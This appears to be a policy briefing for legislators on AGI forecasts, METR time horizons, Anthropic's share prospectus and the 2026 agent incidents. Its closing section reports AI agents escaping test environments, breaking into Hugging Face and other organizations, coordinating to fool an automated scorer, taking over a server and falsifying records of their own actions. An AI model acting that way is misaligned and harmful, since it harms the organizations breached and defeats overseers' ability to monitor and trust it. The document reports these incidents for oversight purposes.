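The return to research measures how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to the effort put into improving it. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term at 1. For the last term, they use the finding that ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point better on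 the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that middle term directly, so the paper roughly estimates it from the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

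With the same method, replacing the fourfold gain with the twelvefold gain from the later Slack polls gives about 17% per point over 16 points, which is above the threshold. But the newest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, and if the gain is spread over 20 points, the figure falls back to about 13%. The result therefore depends on an informal poll that METR considers nearly worthless and on scores that Anthropic has not published. The authors expect the middle term to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

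Even fully automated AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion. New algorithms often need large experiments to test them, so computing power could limit progress. AI may also get better at the narrow, easily checked tasks involved in improving AI without getting better at much else. A witness who says that automated research leads straight to superintelligence should have to explain how the company expects to overcome both obstacles.

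The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In September, he calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than twofold. According to noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued from OpenAI's data that AI could automate only short chunks of the research process. That is a reasonable reading of an intervention rate above 50% on tasks of less than a day. He also pointed to diminishing returns and saw no sign that progress was speeding up. METR's assessment has since weakened that last point, at least for Anthropic. Naam had allowed for this possibility, writing that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next.

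### Time horizons and the month-long task

The other number legislators are likely to see is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

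In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person about 12 hours, according to *Import AI 455*, the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark (Clark, 2026). Managing a task that takes a person a full working month, about 167 hours, would require a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. How soon that happens depends on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 data gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, were near four months, and the longer record back to 2019 suggests around 207 days.

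A model that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a researcher, so the 80% horizon may be more useful than the 50% horizon. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was closer to one-tenth. The table applies both ratios to the 12-hour figure, counting from February 2026.

| Success rate and starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 207 days each |
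|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| 80%, if one-fifth as long (2.4 hours) | 6.1 | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 80%, if one-tenth as long (1.2 hours) | 7.1 | 21 months | 28 months | 48 months |

The same starting measurement gives dates from January 2027 to early 2030. An executive could choose the top left cell and a skeptic the bottom right, and both could truthfully say they were following METR's trend. A committee should ask which success rate and doubling time a witness used. Errors in the starting horizon matter much less. METR cut some recent values by up to 20% in March 2026 after finding a problem in its method, and an error of that size moves the date by only one to two months.

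METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long enough. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and small changes in the method can change the estimate a lot. METR therefore reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Clark mentions that Cotra thought horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 were not unreasonable, but METR cannot check that forecast with its current tasks.

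Even a reliable 167-hour horizon would not show that AI could do a researcher's job. METR's tasks have clear goals and a way to score the result, which research questions usually lack. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed because they made bad choices, even though they had six days and plenty of money left.

### What independent forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the companies disagree by decades, mainly because they are forecasting different events.

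The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and also surveyed superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from volunteers. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, builds its own model of AI progress.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median date |
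|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | Same | 2116 |
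| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four fixed tests, called "weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | None | Mid-2028 |

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. Its medians for AI doing every task and automating every occupation are 69 years apart, though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Its experts gave a 20% chance that it would not, so their unconditional median would be later. None of these dates contradicts Kokotajlo's, since a company could automate its programming long before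 AI outperformed the best lawyers and doctors.

Experts have often underestimated how soon AI would reach benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents' main forecast date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

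These misses are a reason to put more weight on early dates than the medians suggest. But experts could greatly underestimate how fast AI's exam scores will improve and still be roughly right about when it can do whole occupations, because AI has often passed tests long before it could do the job. The collaborators on the Kirgis study showed both patterns. They underestimated the agents' engineering, but their median estimate of the chance that a paper would reach at least a weak accept was only 30%, and neither paper did.

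Forecasts have moved again since METR's assessment. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. The median forecast for this happening by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Anthropic's near doubling makes the superforecasters' number look low, though it uses a different measure and does not settle the question. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

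*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the AI Futures Project and the safety researcher Paul Christiano both shortened their timelines in November. The project now seems to think it more likely than not that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. That is a large change from the end of September, when its leader told the Senate that the chance was about 50% by the end of 2028. Thezvi, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance below 50% for 2027 and worries that some people are overreacting. His worry is reasonable, because the forecasters were all responding to one assessment of one company, and METR itself was unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

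Kokotajlo's earlier revision was in the same direction. In the first quarter of 2026, he moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had updated its time-horizon data. Changing a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but a date that can move by more than a year in one quarter is a poor basis for a statutory deadline.

Clark has published a forecast that can eventually be scored, unlike much of what executives tell Congress. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. The forecast would be more useful if he specified how to determine whether a system can do this.

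### The records that would settle it

Companies hold most of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think AI companies could collect and share, and parts of the list would work as a document request. The table combines some of their items with requests about the companies' claims.

| Request | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's rating instructions, the unit behind its 26%, and a random sample of the work for outside experts to rate again | Whether Claude really led the work, and whether the share refers to hours, tasks or something else |
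| OpenAI's test for a "research intern", the date it adopted the test, and results on multi-day tasks with the uncertain cases included | Whether the system meets the definition, and how often people had to rescue it |
| Training compute and test scores for each major model since 2024, released or not | How much progress comes from better methods and how much from more computing power |
| Quarterly research spending, split between staff, experiments and running AI agents | How strong the feedback loop is and what might limit it |
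| Any trial that gave a newer model to randomly chosen research teams | Whether a better model speeds up research, without relying on staff opinion |
| The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report | Whether METR's conclusions follow from what it saw |

The spending figures may be the most valuable, because Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets companies spend running AI agents. Randomized trials are expensive, and few companies may have run one. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff would barely help, automated researchers would not speed up the company much either.

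Some of these records would help competitors, so a committee should expect to read them in confidence and publish only summaries. The companies cannot easily object that compiling them is impossible, because Anthropic assembled much of this material for METR, and OpenAI has written that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. *2027*, a post by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated a newer model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. If so, a committee can ask for the test results behind the rating.

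One set of answers will go out of date within months, so the committee should ask for the same figures every quarter, calculated the same way. It should also ask each company to write down now what it expects those figures to be at the end of 2027, with probabilities.

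## Anthropic's share prospectus: the same claims made under securities law

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic published its own, a Form S-1, on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The filing covers much of the same ground as the company's testimony and essays, but investors can sue over what it gets wrong, which makes it a useful check on what executives tell legislators.

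Anthropic's prospectus has 335 pages, and 93 of them are risk factors, the section where a company lists what could hurt investors. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors in its own prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The page count alone proves little. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

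### What investors heard, and what everyone else heard

**Existential risk.** Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people weaponized it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

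The filing's warning is startling for a prospectus, but it is milder and less specific than what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10% within the next decade, though he stressed that the risk from current models was low (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The passages reporters quoted from the filing contain no such numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought it played the danger down "quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

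**Recursive self-improvement.** Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could therefore undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into its successors. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

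Five weeks later Amodei asked Congress for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to stop short of fully automating AI development, or to hold back only if the law also restrains its rivals. A committee should ask how far the company intends to automate that work if Congress passes no such limits.

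A September draft of the filing did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The company had said separately that safety work used roughly 6% of its AI research computing in one sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, but it is low for a company whose chief executive writes that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Legislators could add this figure to their quarterly requests and ask the company to include its definition of safety work.

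In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. In the closest passage that reporters quoted from the filing, Anthropic warns that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but gives no date.

Anthropic also told investors that it might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place. Yet in the draft that Wang and Soni describe, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". The company released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic commits in the filing to letting in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost as much access as employees, but makes the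 rest of its pacing plan depend on the whole industry.

OpenAI has no public filing that exposes it to shareholder suits as Anthropic's prospectus does, so its public warnings can't yet be checked against one. It announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 and that going public "may be a while", because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). A listing could come as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A committee could ask OpenAI for the draft, and should compare the company's public warnings with the final version once OpenAI publishes it.

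### What the law does to a forecast

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and most do not have to show that they read the document. Directors, underwriters and the executives who signed it can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The company has no such defense, though it can argue that something else caused the investors' losses.

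This is a much lower bar than the one for punishing a lie to Congress, which requires a knowing falsehood and a Justice Department willing to prosecute. Buyers paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares at $83 each, and Section 11 damages can run up to the offering price. But buyers have little to recover while the shares trade above $83.

Forecasts and opinions are harder to challenge under securities law than statements of fact. The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

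The Court left investors two main ways to challenge a stated opinion. They can show that the company did not hold the opinion, or that it left out facts about how it had formed the opinion, if those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would have assumed. For example, if a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will probably assume that it did not ignore contrary advice from its lawyers.

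The September draft of Anthropic's filing included opinions of this kind, such as the company's belief that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". Investors could have a claim under *Omnicare* if Anthropic kept that sentence in the final version while it had internal research showing that customers did not care about safety. The market's failure to reward reliable and secure AI would not be enough by itself to support a claim.

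Timelines raise a similar question. If the board plans around a particular date for automated AI research, but the company discloses only that AI "could" progress faster than the company can evaluate it, investors might argue that the vague wording misled them. No court seems to have decided such a case, and the argument would probably be hard to win. Still, the possibility of such a claim gives a committee another reason to ask for the board's planning forecast.

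In 1995, Congress gave most public companies extra legal protection for their forecasts. Under this safe harbor, a private suit over a forecast generally fails if the company labeled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Lawmakers thought IPO investors needed more protection because the company has no track record as a public company. The forecasts in Anthropic's S-1 therefore carry more legal risk than those in its later reports to shareholders.

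None of this makes the warnings in the S-1 reliable as forecasts, because the law mainly discourages companies from leaving risks out, not from overstating them. Investors often sue over a danger that a company failed to mention, but they can hardly ever sue because a disaster it warned of never happened. Courts also tend to excuse a failed forecast if specific warnings came with it, and this court-made protection still applies to IPOs. Anthropic therefore risks very little by adding another paragraph that begins "our models could", and may avoid large legal losses. Lawyers at any developer would probably recommend listing extinction as a risk even if they considered it extremely unlikely.

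Even a company that overwarns can mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when the event has already happened. Anthropic appears to have written its prospectus with this in mind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do.

Legislators will therefore learn most from the filing's statements of present fact, especially those that make the shares less attractive. For example, Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". An Anthropic witness could hardly claim not to know about these problems after the company had disclosed them to investors.

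### Who gains from a frightening forecast?

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, but it had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Anthropic could meet those commitments only by growing very rapidly, so investors have to believe that AI will become far more capable. The same forecast that alarms senators may therefore encourage shareholders. The founders also stood to gain personally. They sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which at $83 each comes to about $1.9 billion.

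A reputation for taking danger seriously also attracts staff. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Dramatic claims can also support rules that burden a company's rivals more than the company itself.

Other incentives could lead a company to hide that it expects AGI soon. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". A frightening public forecast makes that response more likely. People who later sue over harm caused by AI may also be able to quote the forecast to show that the company foresaw the danger. Insurance might not cover the damages, since Anthropic says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

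Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. The critics' best evidence is timing. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on June 1, and on June 4 it published an account of how fast AI was taking over its development work. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, lists several warnings issued near product launches or fundraising, but its writer concedes that he cannot prove anyone timed them deliberately.

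The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic releases models every few weeks and spent almost six months preparing to go public, so nearly anything it published in that period would fall close to a launch or a financing event. Amodei also worked on AI risk in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he probably didn't invent his concern to sell Claude. But sincerity doesn't make his predicted dates accurate, and a company can exploit beliefs its leaders really hold.

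The second charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, objects to letting the industry police itself when the man proposing to slow the race runs the company winning it (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can afford the government testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods it wants the law to require, while a laboratory trying to catch up would face the same costs with a fraction of the money.

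Amodei writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution". He also argues that responsible companies set off a "Race to the Top", because rivals copy any practice that attracts recruits and customers. Against the charge of regulatory capture, his defenders can point out that his rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. This spares small companies but does not help a challenger about to reach the frontier, so much of the objection still stands.

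Anthropic's lobbying supports the charge more than its essays do. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that the company had been pitching a draft bill on Capitol Hill that would preempt state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that language. By November, Amodei was writing that federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly supports that position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A committee should ask for the revised bill text and judge the company by it.

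### Cheap talk and costly signals

Since incentives push in both directions, a legislator cannot correct for hype by discounting every claim by the same amount. It is more useful to ask whether a claim is what economists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be checked. Lying to Congress about present facts can be a crime, so not all testimony is cheap talk, but a vague forecast of AGI is close to it.

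Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows the truth and a receiver acts on the sender's report. Both want the action to fit the truth, but the sender would prefer it to lean in one direction. The receiver expects some exaggeration and discounts the message, so the sender can credibly give only a broad range, not an exact figure. The more the two sides' interests diverge, the fewer ranges the sender has to choose from.

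A simple version puts the urgency of AI risk on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. Suppose a company always wants legislators to act as if urgency were 0.1 higher than it is. It can credibly convey only whether urgency is below or above 0.3. Legislators who hear "low" act as if urgency were 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" act as if it were 0.65, the middle of the upper range. A company that knows the true value is 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so a company that knows the value is higher prefers to report "high". If the company wanted a response 0.25 or more above the truth, its message would carry no information.

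Congress may learn from the statement "AGI may be only a few years away" that the company considers the matter fairly urgent, but probably not whether to prepare for 2028 or 2033.

A costly signal can convey more, as Michael Spence's 1973 model of education explained. An employer can learn something from a degree if less able applicants find it harder to earn. Expense alone is not enough, because a bluffer who could bear it just as easily would send the same signal. A company's sacrifice therefore supports its claim only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to make the sacrifice if the claim were false.

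**An illustration with invented numbers.** A legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's claim is true, for example that its systems will be able to do AI research without people within two years. She then hears the company make a statement that it would make with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 = 27%

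Out of 100 such claims, 20 would be true and 80 false. She would hear the statement in 18 of the true cases and 48 of the false ones, so most of the statements she heard would still be false. She would raise her estimate much more after hearing a statement that the company would make with probability 0.5 if the claim were true and only 0.1 if it were false.

| Type of statement | Probability if true | Probability if false | Estimate after hearing it | Estimate if the company stays silent |
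|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Costly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 12% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the low-risk statement and 5 for the high-risk one. The last column shows that silence can also be informative. If nearly every company with a true claim would make it, the legislator has strong reason to doubt that a silent company has one.

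Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to. Three independent, easily made statements would raise her estimate from 20% to about 46%, but three executives who make the same claim for the same commercial reason are not independent. On November 30, a few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Their agreement with Amodei deserves some weight because the companies compete, but they also share many incentives.

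### Was the six-week delay a costly signal?

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic would use the time for security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic could lose a meaningful part of any lead it has.

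The S-1 supports the claim that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had recently put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue. Inventing a delay in a registration statement would have exposed the company to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches, which is scathing about the essay, believes Anthropic moved something.

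How much Anthropic gave up is much less certain. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. It also released new models on November 9, ten days before the listing, so any loss from the delay will appear only when the delayed model would have reached customers. Better protection against theft is valuable to a trillion-dollar company whatever it believes about AGI. OpenAI had recently delayed work as well, so Anthropic loses less ground to its closest rival by waiting.

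Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement, but reports of the gain differ because they cover different times of day. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 8% in early trading. A Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times gave a gain of more than 10% later on. The shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The founders own roughly 10% of the company, so the day's rise added about $26 billion to their stake on paper, although most of their shares are locked up for up to a year.

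Anthropic's shares may have risen that day for reasons other than investors' approval of the delay. The price had fallen below $83 the week before and was recovering. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Investors could also have read about the delay five weeks earlier in the S-1, so the news should already have been in the price. The rise does show that announcing the delay did no visible damage to the company's value, which makes the announcement a weak signal.

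The delay is probably only a little better as evidence than another essay would have been. A company that privately thought dangerous AI was near might well have delayed, but so might one that needed better security or had a training run that was not ready. If the probabilities of a delay in these two cases were 0.5 and 0.25, again invented numbers, the legislator's 20% would rise to 33%. Even then, the delay would be evidence of Anthropic's beliefs about danger, and only indirectly of when AGI will arrive.

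Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. Amodei says the company held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance, had more visible consequences. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the resulting lawsuits continue. But that refusal is better evidence of which uses Anthropic will accept than of how soon it expects AGI.

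With little effort, Anthropic could make the present delay much more informative by showing an embedded evaluator the original training schedule and writing down in advance what its security and alignment work must achieve before pretraining begins. The run is due to start in January, as the new committees take over, so the committees could ask for both documents before then.

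## The 2026 agent incidents: what companies disclosed, and when

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems while their developers were training or testing them. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools such as a web browser. The dates on which each company found out, warned the victims and told the public are good evidence of how far Congress can rely on developers to report on themselves. Legislators can check these disclosures much sooner than they can check AGI forecasts, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

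### From intrusion to disclosure

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running its agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible.

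In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI looked into its agents' behavior after an alert on July 19. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and it told Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to such access, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500.

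A third case involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident took place on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on September 10. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

| Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected or to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take administrator control of an internal OpenAI server, June 26 to July 4 | First alert June 27; extent found July 5 | July 6, to the maker of the server's software | In detail on August 26 |
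| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, to Hugging Face | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | August | September 10, to the Australian government | By the Australian hearing of October 6 |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | In a review begun July 23 | July 27 | July 30 |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach nine days after the breach began and seven days after it ended, and told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic did not notice its earliest incident for 84 to 113 days, a range that reflects the company dating the incident only to April. Once its review began, Anthropic took four days to send notices and seven to go public. In both cases, nearly all the delay came before the company knew what had happened.

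In the Medicare case, by contrast, the Australian government went 84 days without notice, and OpenAI had known for at least ten of those days and perhaps as many as 40. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agents had done, but a government that runs a health portal would want to be told while the developer was still checking.

These delays may understate the problem because they cover only incidents that came to light. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of the three organizations Anthropic's models entered had not detected anything, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and without that prompt it might not have found these breaches until much later.

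### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's first statement was prompt but left out a good deal. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) told the public that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the July 19 alert. Five weeks later, the company published a fuller chronology showing that its staff had seen related behavior since May.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a server that OpenAI had given them for installing software. By May 26, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw the notes and cases of forbidden internet access.

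On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, which were using the server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the server failed on July 4, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8 agents found another way out of the test environment.

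The company says leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the agents' message board at the time. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response "with the benefit of hindsight". This explanation is plausible for the first stray notes in May, but harder to accept for July 5, when responders knew that agents had taken over a server and the tests were due to resume within two days.

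OpenAI privately reported the server's security flaw to the software maker on July 6, one day after finding the takeover. Such private reports are a long-standing custom among security teams, but there was no equally settled custom for reporting that a company's own agents had exploited the flaw.

Anthropic traced its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran tests for it. The misunderstanding left the test environment connected to the internet, though the models had been told they had no access. In one run, according to Anthropic's reply to Congress as quoted by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), Mythos 5 recognized that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This may explain the model's behavior, but not why neither company noticed for three months.

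Both developers also described their first accounts as preliminary. Incomplete findings are a fair reason to publish in stages, and so is the need to fix software flaws before describing them to potential attackers. But a company can warn a victim privately without publishing anything, so neither reason justifies delaying that warning.

### What outside investigators added, and what they could not establish

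OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own report.

Roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board used during the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

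The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. In July the company had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could produce a correct answer to any task within hours of finding each other. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to beat. A company that relied on the July account might have concluded that it only needed to store the answers more securely.

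The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. METR found faked entries, all of them small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

METR was frank about what it could not determine:

- **Whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern.** OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, and this was not among them. How the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse were also out of scope.
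- **What happened before and after.** The investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and dealt mostly with the last week. It excluded the early signs in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.
- **How the main model behaves under other conditions.** An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had locked it away, so METR could not run it.
- **Whether the records were complete.** METR thought it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It saw no agent succeed in altering logs afterwards, but could not rule it out.

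The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

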